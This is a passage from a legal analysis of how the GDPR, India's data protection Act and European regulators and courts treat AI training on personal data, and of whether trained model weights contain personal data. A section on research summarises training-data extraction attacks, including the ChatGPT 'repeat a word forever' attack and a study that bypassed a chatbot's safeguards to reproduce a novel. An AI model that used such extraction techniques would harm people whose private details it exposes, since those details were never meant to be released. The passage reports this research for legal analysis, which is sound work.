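ztfr.eu considers the Council's version better than the Commission's but objects that terms such as "disproportionate effort" remain undefined, and asks why AI should get special treatment that comparable processing does not. One answer is that search engines already get comparable treatment from the Court of Justice. It is a partial answer, because other companies that handle text in bulk, such as media-monitoring services, would not benefit from the new exception.

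The exception would require much the same precautions as the EDPB's approach. The main difference is that developers would no longer have to show that they resemble a search engine, though they would still need a legal basis under Article 6. All three premises of the original argument would remain true, but its conclusion would no longer follow, because the list of exceptions would include one for residual sensitive data. Only developers that had tried to keep such data out could use it. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, developers can rely only on the analogy with search engines.

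### India has no such category

The argument does not arise in India, because the Act has no equivalent of Article 9 of the GDPR and applies the same rules to a diagnosis as to a job title. The 2011 rules on sensitive personal data do classify health information as sensitive, but they lose their statutory basis in May 2027.

This leaves people with less protection than in the EU for what they publish about themselves. The Act does not apply at all to the woman's forum remark about her illness, or to a post in which she reveals her religion or sexual orientation.

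The result is nearly the reverse for what others publish about her. A developer needs her consent or another ground in the Act to copy the friend's post, whether it mentions her multiple sclerosis or her promotion. India therefore treats the friend's congratulations about as strictly as the GDPR treats the diagnosis. Indian law also has no counterpart to *GC and Others*, so a developer that collected the post by accident, despite careful filtering, has no special rule to rely on.

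Sensitivity still has a limited role under the Act. The government may consider it when deciding which companies are "significant" and owe extra duties, and the Data Protection Board must consider the type and nature of the data when it sets a penalty. But the maximum penalty for copying the woman's post without a legal basis is the same whatever the post reveals about her. An Indian developer also has less reason to filter out health or political data, because if it removed the diagnosis but kept her name, it would still need her consent for the rest of the post.

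## European regulators and courts on particular companies

Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment takes the lead on the company's processing of personal data across the EU. Meta, X, LinkedIn, Google and OpenAI all have theirs in Ireland, so most European disputes over AI training have reached Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC has usually asked for changes before training starts. It does not appear to have issued a formal decision on whether any company's training was lawful.

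### Meta's 2024 pause

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it wanted to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. In June it told users that training would start on 26 June. noyb complained to authorities in eleven countries. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) reports two of its objections, that the new privacy policy seemed to cover non-public data too and that users could object only to future training. The DPC also raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan before training began.

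*The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that includes noyb, links these complaints and similar ones about X to the EDPB's opinion on AI models, which the DPC requested in September 2024 and received that December. EDRi disliked the opinion's focus on legitimate interest instead of consent. Meta used the opinion to revise its plan.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) consulted the other European authorities and made recommendations to Meta. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), dated 21 May, lists what Meta changed. Meta notified all users in both years, gave them more time, and made the objection form easier to use. It also updated its risk assessments, its methods for removing identifiers, and its filters on the dataset and the model's output. The DPC did not prohibit the training, but required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards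 worked.

However, Euronews (2025) reports that authorities in Belgium, the Netherlands and the German state of Hamburg had warned users in April. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Hamburg authority also opened urgent proceedings to keep German residents' data out of the training for at least three months.

### The Cologne court refuses to stop Meta

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, applied for an injunction against Meta on 12 May 2025, fifteen days before the company's AI training was due to start. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day. In urgent proceedings judges make only a summary assessment, so Meta had to show that its facts were more likely true than not. The law firm Loschelder (2025) notes that the ruling is final, but this applies only to the injunction.

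According to the German text, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the case covered public material in the active accounts of adults and institutions. It did not cover people's conversations with Meta's AI, which Meta also planned to use.

#### Necessity

The judges applied the GDPR's three-part test for legitimate interest. Meta met the first part easily by describing an assistant that would answer questions, help plan holidays and draft texts, all adapted to regional habits.

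On necessity, the consumer organisation argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only the conversations with its AI, and that Meta had to justify every data point. The court saw no reliable alternative. It also refused to set a standard that nobody could meet, because the EDPB had accepted that legitimate interest can support AI training. The court thought scraping the web instead would have been worse, because Meta's safeguards would not protect the people affected and the data would be less regional.

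The court was right about single data points, since no company could show that it needs one particular holiday caption. It was more generous to Meta in accepting that the company needed this archive for a regional model. Pesch doubts that anyone, including Meta, knows whether social media posts will improve the model much. That doubt would matter in a full trial, where Meta would have to prove more.

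#### Expectations

The court found that users could reasonably expect AI training only on what they posted from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta first announced. Before then, much of the public did not know what training a model involved, and such training went far beyond the ordinary product improvements that users might expect. Meta had pointed to other companies' scraping, but the judges held that a possibly abusive industry practice does not shape what people can reasonably expect.

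Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, preferred a starting date of 27 May 2025. He also distinguished between improving an existing service and building a standalone model that anyone can use. He thought the second was much harder for users to foresee.

The court's choice of June 2024 is open to question because Meta postponed its plan that same month, and a user who read about the postponement might have kept posting, assuming the plan would not go ahead. The court answered that Meta's general intention was clear by then. Even with that date, the finding went against Meta for nearly two decades of posts, but Meta won on those posts because people could opt out.

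#### Opting out

Users had about six weeks to object before the training started. They could also make their posts or accounts non-public. The court considered the notices clear and the objection form simple, and relied on statements from a Meta product manager that the form worked apart from ordinary errors.

Pesch argues that those statements did not meet the formal requirements of German law, although the judgment treats them as formal affirmations. The manager also lived in California, where the German penalty for a false statement was a remote threat. Pesch has no evidence that the manager said anything untrue, and the court could have considered informal statements. But a court that relies on informal statements should test them more closely, especially in this case, because the DPC had recently required improvements to the same form.

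The judges acknowledged a bigger gap in the opt-out. Only the person who posted something could keep it out of the training, even if the post was about someone else. Nobody could file an objection for a school, club or business account. The court still found the intrusion fairly small, because the posts were already public and searchable, Meta removed some identifiers, and a detail that appears once in a huge dataset is unlikely to resurface in an answer. Meta also promised not to reuse data in later training after someone asked for its deletion, so that the information would gradually disappear from later models.

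Pesch adds that by September 2025, Meta had stated on its information page that it might still train on data about people who had objected, if that data appeared in other users' public posts.

#### Sensitive data

The court had no doubt that the dataset would contain special-category data. It applied the exception for data that people have made public when users posted about their own illness, but not when others wrote about those users.

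For those posts, the court relied on *GC and Others*, the search engine case. It reasoned that if a company is not looking for sensitive data, the prohibition in Article 9 takes effect only when the person concerned asks for her data to be removed from the post or the dataset. The court also found support in the EU's AI Act. Legislators wanted Europe to lead in AI and knew that developers trained on scraped text, but they did not include a special permission for incidental sensitive data. The court inferred that they thought such training was already possible.

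| Material on Facebook or Instagram | Did she have to expect training? | Who can keep it out? | If it reveals her illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own public post since 26 June 2024 | Yes | She can | The exception for data she made public applies |
| Her own older public post | No | She can | The same exception applies |
| A friend's public post about her | The court did not rely on this | Only the friend | The prohibition waits for her request |
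| A school's public post about her | The court did not rely on this | Only the school, by making it non-public | The prohibition waits for her request |

This part of the decision drew the most criticism. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable". Pesch objects that the court let Meta use sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interest, which Article 9 does not allow. The court reasoned slightly differently, treating the prohibition as inactive until someone asks, but the result is the same for anyone who never asks.

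The analogy is weak because the court conceded that Meta could delete data from a trained model only to a limited extent, so a request made after training comes too late to achieve much. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, by contrast, a developer may not wait for a request. The inference from the AI Act is also doubtful, since the court had noted earlier that the Act generally leaves the GDPR unaffected.

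#### Later harms, and the role of the regulator

The court considered only the training and its direct effects, including the risk that the model might repeat personal data. It left out disinformation and other harms from later use because it thought they were too hard to foresee and could be addressed in separate lawsuits. Pesch suspects that the judges did not realise Meta was building a general-purpose model, because the judgment never mentions Llama, the model's name. This suspicion seems unfair, as the judgment describes a standalone model available to everyone. The better objection is that the judges knew this and still postponed the question of misuse, although the EDPB's opinion tells authorities to consider foreseeable misuse when they assess the training.

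Verbraucherzentrale NRW also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. The court held that putting partly de-identified fragments from Facebook and Instagram into one dataset is not "combining", because Meta did not link the two accounts of the same person. Two people at the hearing, one of them involved on the claimant's side, told Pesch that the judges had said the opposite there, the day before the judgment, and had suggested a delay of two or three months. This proves little about who was right, since judges may change their minds overnight, but it suggests that the case was closer than it appears from the judgment.

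The judges also found it reassuring that the DPC had not prohibited the training. Pesch thinks they gave too much weight to a one-page statement, published the night before the hearing, that cites no provision of the GDPR. The law firm Freshfields (2025), by contrast, finds the ruling convincing and sees its agreement with the DPC and the EDPB as a strength. Agreement with the EDPB's opinion supports the ruling much more than the DPC's decision to wait and see, because the opinion gives reasons.

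### After Cologne

Meta started training on 27 May 2025. That day, the Hamburg authority dropped its own plan to intervene, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position.

SOMI, a Dutch foundation, then asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to stop the training. On 12 August the court dismissed the application because SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April but waited until late June to apply. It therefore did not decide whether the training was lawful. Pesch objects that a lawsuit against training already under way differs from one against a future plan, and that Meta's description of the data had changed in the meantime.

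The Cologne judges could not refer the Article 9 question to the EU's Court of Justice in urgent proceedings, but they said a court hearing the main case should consider doing so. In 2025, Computer Weekly reported that Verbraucherzentrale NRW was still considering whether to pursue the main case. No referral appears to have followed by early December 2026.

noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in May 2025 and raised the possibility of a European class action. noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!*, published in October 2026, mentions the letter but no lawsuit over AI training. The group was preparing its first collective action against an Austrian credit agency instead.

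### X and Grok

X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok without giving the DPC the same chance to intervene first, and the regulator went to court in August 2024. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, this was the DPC's first use of section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask the High Court to suspend processing if people's rights need urgent protection.

X agreed within days to stop using posts it had collected from EU users between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In September it made that undertaking permanent and the court case ended, so the judges never decided whether X had a legal basis. The undertaking covered only those three months of processing and did not settle what X could do with later posts.

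In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train AI. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the inquiry among those opened that year, and the DPC appears not to have issued a decision by early December 2026. An inquiry can end in a fine or an order, and X could challenge the DPC's reasons in court.

### Italy and OpenAI

The Italian case began with a data breach on 20 March 2023, when some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored access about four weeks later, after adding more information, an age check and a form for objecting to training.

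The Garante continued its investigation and announced the result on 20 December 2024. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the authority fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and not properly informing people. The authority also found that OpenAI had failed to report the breach to it. OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

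OpenAI appealed. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court published its full reasoning in May. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court annulled the whole order, including the campaign, because the Garante lacked jurisdiction, and did not examine the alleged violations. The full reasoning therefore does not support the Forum's claim, written immediately after the ruling, that the court had overturned the substance of the decision.

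The problem was the GDPR's one-stop-shop, which makes one national authority the lead regulator for a company established in the EU. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time of the breach, so each national authority could act for itself. In February 2024, nine months before Italy's Garante adopted its decision, an Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users. PPC Land argues that the outcome exposes a structural weakness in European enforcement.

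A single lead authority spares a company more than two dozen possibly conflicting orders, but it is hard to see why a company's later choice of office should decide who may judge its earlier conduct, particularly if the new authority does not take up the case. The Garante sent its file to the DPC in December 2024 so that the DPC could investigate any continuing violations, but the DPC does not appear to have issued a decision on them. As a result, no European authority or court has a ruling in force on whether OpenAI could lawfully train its early models on scraped data. Canada's privacy offices did rule on those models and found that OpenAI had no valid consent.

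### DeepSeek and Clearview AI

The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it had scraped any for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante rejected this and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

Clearview AI, which Canadian commissioners also ordered to stop offering its face search tool in their provinces, has received larger fines in Europe than OpenAI. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The authorities held that it had no legal basis for copying people's photographs from the web and that its facial templates were special-category data. Because Clearview has no establishment in the EU, the one-stop-shop did not prevent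 each country from acting, but the fines are also hard to collect. Clearview denies that the GDPR applies to it and does not appear to have paid them.

These decisions are of limited use as precedents for language models because Clearview collected images of faces to identify people, whereas a chatbot's developer usually does not aim to identify anyone.

### The DPC's record from 2021 to 2025

In September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a report that describes its supervision of AI as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. A company explains a planned product and supplies its risk assessments, and the DPC comments before the launch.

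The DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in those five years. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that most of this work ended in recommendations. The companies included Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and DeepSeek. Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, writes that AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's dealings with controllers, and that generative AI made up 79% of that share.

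The DPC says it secured significant improvements on legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children, which indicates where companies' plans most often fell short. In its earlier 2025 entry for an international privacy award, the DPC counted 97 recommendations to companies before they began processing. Data Protection Commission (2025) names ten of them. An award entry presents the work favourably, and the number of recommendations does not show how far companies followed them.

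LinkedIn told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2025 that it would start training its own models on members' data in November. *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) reports that LinkedIn then reduced the kinds of data it would use and the period the data would cover. It also improved its protection of under-18s and added filters for groups likely to contain sensitive posts, such as those about trade unions. These changes kept data out of the training set, which helps people who never see an opt-out form.

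The Data Protection Commission's latest intervention concerns AI agents, which can act for a user inside other services such as email. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could reach. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, the regulator says that such training does not comply with the GDPR and that the companies have promised not to do it. It was particularly concerned about people who write to an agent's user without knowing that the agent can read their messages. Some companies also promised not to train on special-category data, but talks on this continue.

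### Talks before launch, fines afterwards

The great advantage of informal supervision is that regulators can act before a model is trained. Meta or LinkedIn can leave a post out of a dataset far more easily than it can remove the post's influence from a finished model. A formal inquiry takes years, and by the time it ends the company may have retired the model, as OpenAI had when Canada's privacy offices reported their findings.

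Outsiders learn little about the law from these talks. In its statements, the DPC lists what a company changed but does not explain why the changes were enough, or whether smaller ones would have been. The people whose posts are at issue take no part, and someone who disagrees with the outcome has no decision to appeal. Brazil's authority, by contrast, began with a formal order against Meta, though it eventually accepted notices and an opt-out much like those in Europe.

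A court can also give a regulator's silence legal weight that the regulator did not intend. The Cologne court counted the DPC's restraint in Meta's favour. Six months later, the DPC wrote that it "has not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's training. Its statement on Meta had not included this warning, but other courts should read that statement as if it had.

Regulators have had more influence over platforms that train on their own users' posts than over companies that scrape data. When a platform notifies its users that it plans to train on their posts, campaigners and regulators learn of the plan too, but they tend to find out about scraping later. Italy's regulator looked into ChatGPT's training data only after the chatbot had been public for months and had suffered a data breach.

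Scrapers generally have a weaker legal position than platforms. The Cologne ruling rested heavily on Meta having told users through its app that they could opt out, and the court described scraping as the more serious intrusion. A scraper could still use the court's points about data that is already public and about the small effect on any one person. But it could not rely on Meta's notices to users, which were decisive for posts written before June 2024.

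The ruling doesn't help much with posts about other people either, and a platform often cannot notify those people. The DPC recognized this problem with private messages and opposed training on them altogether. For public posts, it accepted filters and the removal of identifiers. The DPC's inquiry into X could produce its first reasoned decision on whether those measures are enough.

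## Whether a trained model contains personal data

When training ends, the developer has the dataset, which contains the friend's post about the woman, and the model's parameters, or weights, which may also contain her personal data. If they do, storing the weights is processing, every company that downloads them needs a legal basis, and she can ask to see, correct or erase the data about her in the model. If they do not, the developer can delete the dataset and then keep, sell or publish the weights with no further duties under data protection law. She would still have rights over information about her that people type into a chatbot or that appears in its answers, but not over the model itself.

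### The Hamburg argument

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) makes the best-known case that a model's weights contain no personal data. It starts with how language models process text, which is in chunks called tokens that are usually smaller than a word. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes eight tokens, including "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Software turns each token into numbers, and training adjusts the model to predict which token is likely to come next in a given context. After "Mü", for example, "ller" may be more likely than "he", which would form *Mühe* ("effort"). According to the commissioner, this difference in likelihood reflects a pattern in the language and is not information about anyone called Mia Müller.

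In its legal analysis, the paper compares a model's contents with things that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, but a token doesn't. The commissioner thinks the same is true of the learned relations between tokens. The paper also rejects a comparison with encryption, because a key restores an encrypted text completely, while nothing restores a whole training set from a model. Denmark's data protection authority had reached the same conclusion in 2023, likening a model to a statistical report.

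Whether a model contains the woman's personal data depends on whether someone can get the sentence about her back out. The argument from tokens would also imply that a text file of the friend's post contains no personal data, because the file consists of numbers that stand for letters, and no single letter is about her. The EDPB similarly says in its 2024 opinion that information can relate to a person even if only software can read it.

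A stronger argument that a model contains no personal data is that it cannot reproduce most of its training data. For that material, the comparison with a statistical report is fair. But the model still contains whatever it has memorised. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues on this basis that a model which has memorised personal data could itself be personal data. The dispute therefore depends on how much models memorise and how hard the memorised data is to extract.

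### What researchers have extracted

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues used OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 to generate 600,000 pieces of text. They ranked these by signs of memorisation, such as the model giving the exact wording an unusually high probability, and checked 1,800 of the highest-ranked. They confirmed that 604 contained text from the training data. Of those, 46 named individuals outside news reports and 32 gave contact details. Some of the extracted passages appeared in only one training document each.

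Nasr and colleagues attacked ChatGPT two years later, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They asked it to repeat one word forever. After a while it stopped repeating and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, which they confirmed by matching against nine terabytes of web text. Of the outputs they tested for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised personal details.

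The Hamburg commissioner knew of both experiments and doubted that they mattered legally. The Court of Justice does not treat someone as identifiable if the only means of identifying them are illegal or take disproportionate effort. The commissioner argued that extraction might be ruled out for both reasons, because it takes expertise and time as well as the $200, and bypassing a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. A match can also be a coincidence, and an attacker without the training data cannot tell a memorised fact from an invented one.

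This is partly right, since if a model writes that a woman with a common name is a teacher, a match with a real teacher is weak evidence that the model contains her data. A correct phone number beside the right name is stronger evidence, and anyone can check it by calling. In the ChatGPT attack, researchers typed an unusual request into a public service. Developers tend to block such requests once researchers publish them, but they cannot do this for models whose weights other people have already downloaded.

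*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) gives a better idea of how often models reproduce personal data from their training. The researchers took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of Pythia, a family of open research models. They gave each model the text that came just before each item and checked whether it completed the item exactly. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, did so for 13.6% of the items, and the smallest, with 160 million, for 2.7%. The test favours the attacker because it supplies the preceding text. A real attacker would need to have that text already, and so may well have the page containing the item.

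The clearest figures for large commercial models concern books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues gave four chatbots the opening of the first Harry Potter novel and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the book nearly word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped at about 4%. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the experiment shows that language models can retain specific text as well as general patterns.

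This is much weaker evidence about the woman. Harry Potter is copied and quoted across the web, and repetition makes memorisation far more likely, whereas the friend's post may exist only once. People whose details recur are more exposed, such as those in the news or someone whose email address appears on every page of a club's website. Masking private individuals' names before training should lower the risk further. The chance of extracting any one obscure post is probably small, but across billions of posts some will be extracted, and nobody can predict which.

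### Recall, inference and invention

These experiments test verbatim recall. A chatbot can also produce personal data about the woman in two other ways, and neither is good evidence that the weights contain any.

The first is inference. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2024) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Because the comments were in the request, the model needed only general knowledge, such as which city has a particular kind of road junction. If a company did this with the woman's forum posts, the answer would be personal data, possibly of a sensitive kind, even if the model's weights had held nothing about her beforehand. The company would need a legal basis for producing it.

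The other is invention. *Generative AI and Data Protection* describes a complaint that noyb filed in Austria over false information ChatGPT had given about a real person. OpenAI did not correct the information or answer a request to say what data it had processed. In a second complaint, filed in Norway in 2025, noyb reported that ChatGPT had falsely told a man he had murdered two of his sons. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

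A false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data. Even the Hamburg commissioner accepts that someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime can demand correction of its output. It is less clear whether the model's weights contain the falsehood. The EDPB counts inaccurate data, "because statistically inferred", among the personal data that one might extract from a model. Taken literally, that would mean a model contains every false claim about a person that anyone can get it to produce. A more sensible test would be whether the chatbot repeats the same claim. If it names a different crime each time, it is inventing its answers, but if it names the same one in a hundred separate conversations, the false claim is hard to distinguish from a stored one and does the person the same harm.

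### The EDPB's test

The EDPB rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model designed to supply personal data about people in its training set never is. The board's examples are a generator fine-tuned to mimic one person's voice, and a model built to answer questions about particular people with their data. For every other model, authorities decide case by case. The model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

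1. that someone extracts the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model;
2. that someone obtains such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

Both must hold "for any data subject", so a low average risk is not enough if a few people remain exposed. The authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are likely depends on cost, time, available technology, what other information people have and who can access the model. An internal tool that only employees use may need less testing than weights that anyone can download, though the authority must also allow for leaks and unintended uses.

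The developer has to supply the evidence. The board's list is not exhaustive, and no item on it is decisive:

- how the developer chose its sources, and which ones it left out;
- whether it considered anonymous or pseudonymised data, and what it filtered out before training;
- training methods that reduce memorisation, above all differential privacy;
- internal or external audits, including reviews of the code;
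- tests against known attacks, with a record of who ran them, when, how and with what results;
- the ratio of training data to parameters, and an analysis of how that affects the model;
- risk assessments, the advice of the company's data protection officer, and what it told the companies that deploy the model.

Attacks used to test a model include membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set, and model inversion, which tries to reconstruct training data from the model's behaviour. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attack tested. Filters on a chatbot's answers reduce the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries, but not the likelihood of extracting it from the model itself, since someone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter. A developer that fails to convince the data protection authority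 that its model is anonymous may also be in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance.

VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, points out that ChatGPT will name the head of Switzerland's data protection authority when asked who holds the post. If the answer comes from training and not from a web search, an ordinary question, with no attack, is enough to obtain a living person's data, and ChatGPT seems to fail the board's test. To pass, a chatbot would have to be unable to say who governs France. The test can therefore separate careful from careless developers of narrow models, such as fraud detectors, but general-purpose language models will nearly always count as not anonymous under it.

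A model may contain the data of a thousand politicians and nothing about the woman, whose rights concern only her own data. She would need some sign that the model can produce her data, and the developer would need some way to check. VISCHER's view lies between Hamburg's and the board's. It regards the prompt as the means of identification, so whether the model contains personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter a prompt that draws it out in a given application.

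### *EDPS v SRB* and the company that holds only the weights

In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on whether the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, considered whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular after it failed in 2017. The SRB collected their comments, replaced their names with codes and passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes back to names (datenschutz notizen, *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*). Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed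 with them.

The court made three findings that bear on AI models. Comments express personal opinions, so they relate to the people who wrote them. Coded data is not automatically personal "in all cases and for every person", as quoted in Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*; whether it is personal for a recipient depends on whether that recipient has means reasonably likely to identify the people. The duty to inform people about the recipients of their data, however, depends on the controller's position when it collects the data, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the regulation's definitions match the GDPR's.

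A hospital that downloads an open model and never sees the training data is in a weaker position than Deloitte to argue that it holds no personal data. Both hold a file whose contents they seem unable to trace to anyone, but Deloitte lacked the codes, which stayed with the SRB. If the friend's post is recoverable at all, the hospital can recover it from the weights without a second file.

The hospital's better argument is that nobody is reasonably likely to extract the woman's data from the model. This holds if the hospital uses the model only to sort invoices and nobody can type questions into it. That reasoning fits both VISCHER's view and the court's approach. The argument is much weaker if the hospital offers staff a general chatbot. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* explains that, under the stricter view, a company deploying the model must then check how the developer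 trained it, which takes considerable effort. A company that only sends requests to a model on the developer's servers does not hold the weights and need only consider what it sends and receives.

Because the developer held the dataset, its duty to inform people does not depend on what a recipient of the weights could work out. Publishing the weights may make its position worse. In a 2023 case on vehicle identification numbers, the Court of Justice held that data can become personal, indirectly, for a company that passes it to others who can identify people. That reasoning applies to a developer that releases weights to millions of strangers, some of them skilled attackers, even if it never tries to extract anything itself.

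PYMNTS, a business news outlet, reports that the EDPB's newer guidance on anonymisation also accepts that whether data is personal depends on who is processing it. This is hard to reconcile with part of the board's 2024 opinion, which considers what anyone might extract from a model, including people who were never meant to have it. The two are consistent if this broad test applies to the developer, which decides who gets the weights, and a narrower test applies to each recipient.

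### Article 25a

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would have written the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. According to a draft recital reproduced by the Council of the EU, passing information to someone who can identify the person would make it personal data only for that recipient. This would have removed the difficulty that the 2023 case created for developers that publish weights.

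The EU's data protection bodies objected that the new definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The member states dropped the definition early in 2026, though Sweden wanted to keep discussing it, and turned to a separate article on pseudonymisation, now numbered 25a. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, describes a September draft under which pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation unable to identify the individual. The position agreed in October keeps the existing definition and adds the new article, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for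 Digital Omnibus talks*, therefore overstates the change by describing that position as a relative definition of personal data.

Article 25a would help developers most before training. A startup that received patients' records with the names replaced by codes, and had no access to the key linking codes to names, could argue that the records were not personal data in its hands. The article fits model weights badly. The GDPR defines pseudonymisation as processing that leaves data attributable to a person only with additional information, which the controller keeps separately, and training does not separate information in this way. Anyone can write a prompt, and nobody keeps it separately, which weakens any argument that the prompt is the additional information.

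### Weights under India's Act

No Indian authority appears to have considered whether weights are personal data. The Act's definition of data includes any representation of information suitable for processing "by automated means". Weights that can reproduce the friend's post represent the information in it, in a form that only a machine can use. The Hamburg argument would be harder to make under this definition. The Act also lacks an equivalent of the European test of means reasonably likely to be used, so an Indian court would have to decide how much effort is too much and whose effort counts.

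If a court held that weights can contain personal data, the Act would apply to old models as it does to old datasets. From May 2027, a developer with a model on an Indian server would need consent or another ground in the Act for any personal data the model had memorised that people had not published themselves. The woman would gain less than in Europe. She could complain about the model but, because she never consented, she could not require the developer to remove her data from it.

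If the law excludes personal data that a woman has published herself, does the exclusion still apply when a model repeats that data? If a chatbot reproduces her blog post about her new job word for word, the company can argue that this is the same representation she made public, stored in another form. This argument is weaker for a paraphrase, because she published the fact but not those words. The exclusion does not cover an invented story that her last employer dismissed her, because she never made that public. The same is true of inferences about her.

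A company relying on the exclusion would also have to show where the chatbot's answer came from. The chatbot may have learned of the new job from her blog, which the Act does not cover, or from the friend's congratulations, which it does. The company could search its training dataset for both pages, unless it had deleted the dataset to protect people's privacy. It would then have only the model's weights, which do not record which page a sentence came from.

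## Consent withdrawn after training

A person who does not want a developer to use her data has up to three options. She can withdraw consent she gave earlier, object to processing that never relied on her consent, or demand erasure, which means asking the company to delete the data. The law attaches different conditions to each, although people call all of them "opting out". If a developer scraped her data without asking, she cannot withdraw consent, because she never gave any.

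### The three rights under the GDPR

Article 7(3) lets a person withdraw consent at any time and without giving a reason, and the company must make withdrawing as easy as consenting was. Withdrawal does not make the company's earlier use of the data unlawful. If a company trained a model in March with a person's valid consent and she withdraws it in July, the training stays lawful, but the company loses its legal basis for anything it goes on doing with her data.

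The right to object, in Article 21, is the one that fits scraping, because it applies where a company relies on legitimate interest. An objector must give personal grounds, and in its consultation draft *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), France's data protection authority, CNIL, gave two examples: compromising photographs in a dataset, and things a person wrote online as a minor. While the company considers the objection, the objector can require it under Article 18 to store the data without otherwise using it.

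Article 17 requires a company to delete personal data if the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis exists, if the person has successfully objected to the processing, if the company processed the data unlawfully, or if it no longer needs the data. Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal claims, and research that deletion would seriously impair.

The woman in the friend's post, item (b), can therefore obtain erasure in two ways. She can object, and the developer may then weigh its reasons against hers. She can also argue that the developer never had a legal basis for copying the post, which would rule out that weighing. The second argument gets her more if it succeeds, but she would have to show that the developer fails the balancing test, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Her position is better if the post reveals her illness, because the developer then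 also needs an exception for sensitive data.

### Finding one person in the data

A developer can act on these requests only if it can tell which data relates to the person making them. If it cannot, Article 11 suspends the rights in Articles 15 to 20 until she supplies the details needed to identify her data. Article 11 does not suspend the right to object, which is in Article 21, but this makes little practical difference because Article 12 lets a developer decline any of these requests, including objections, if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person.

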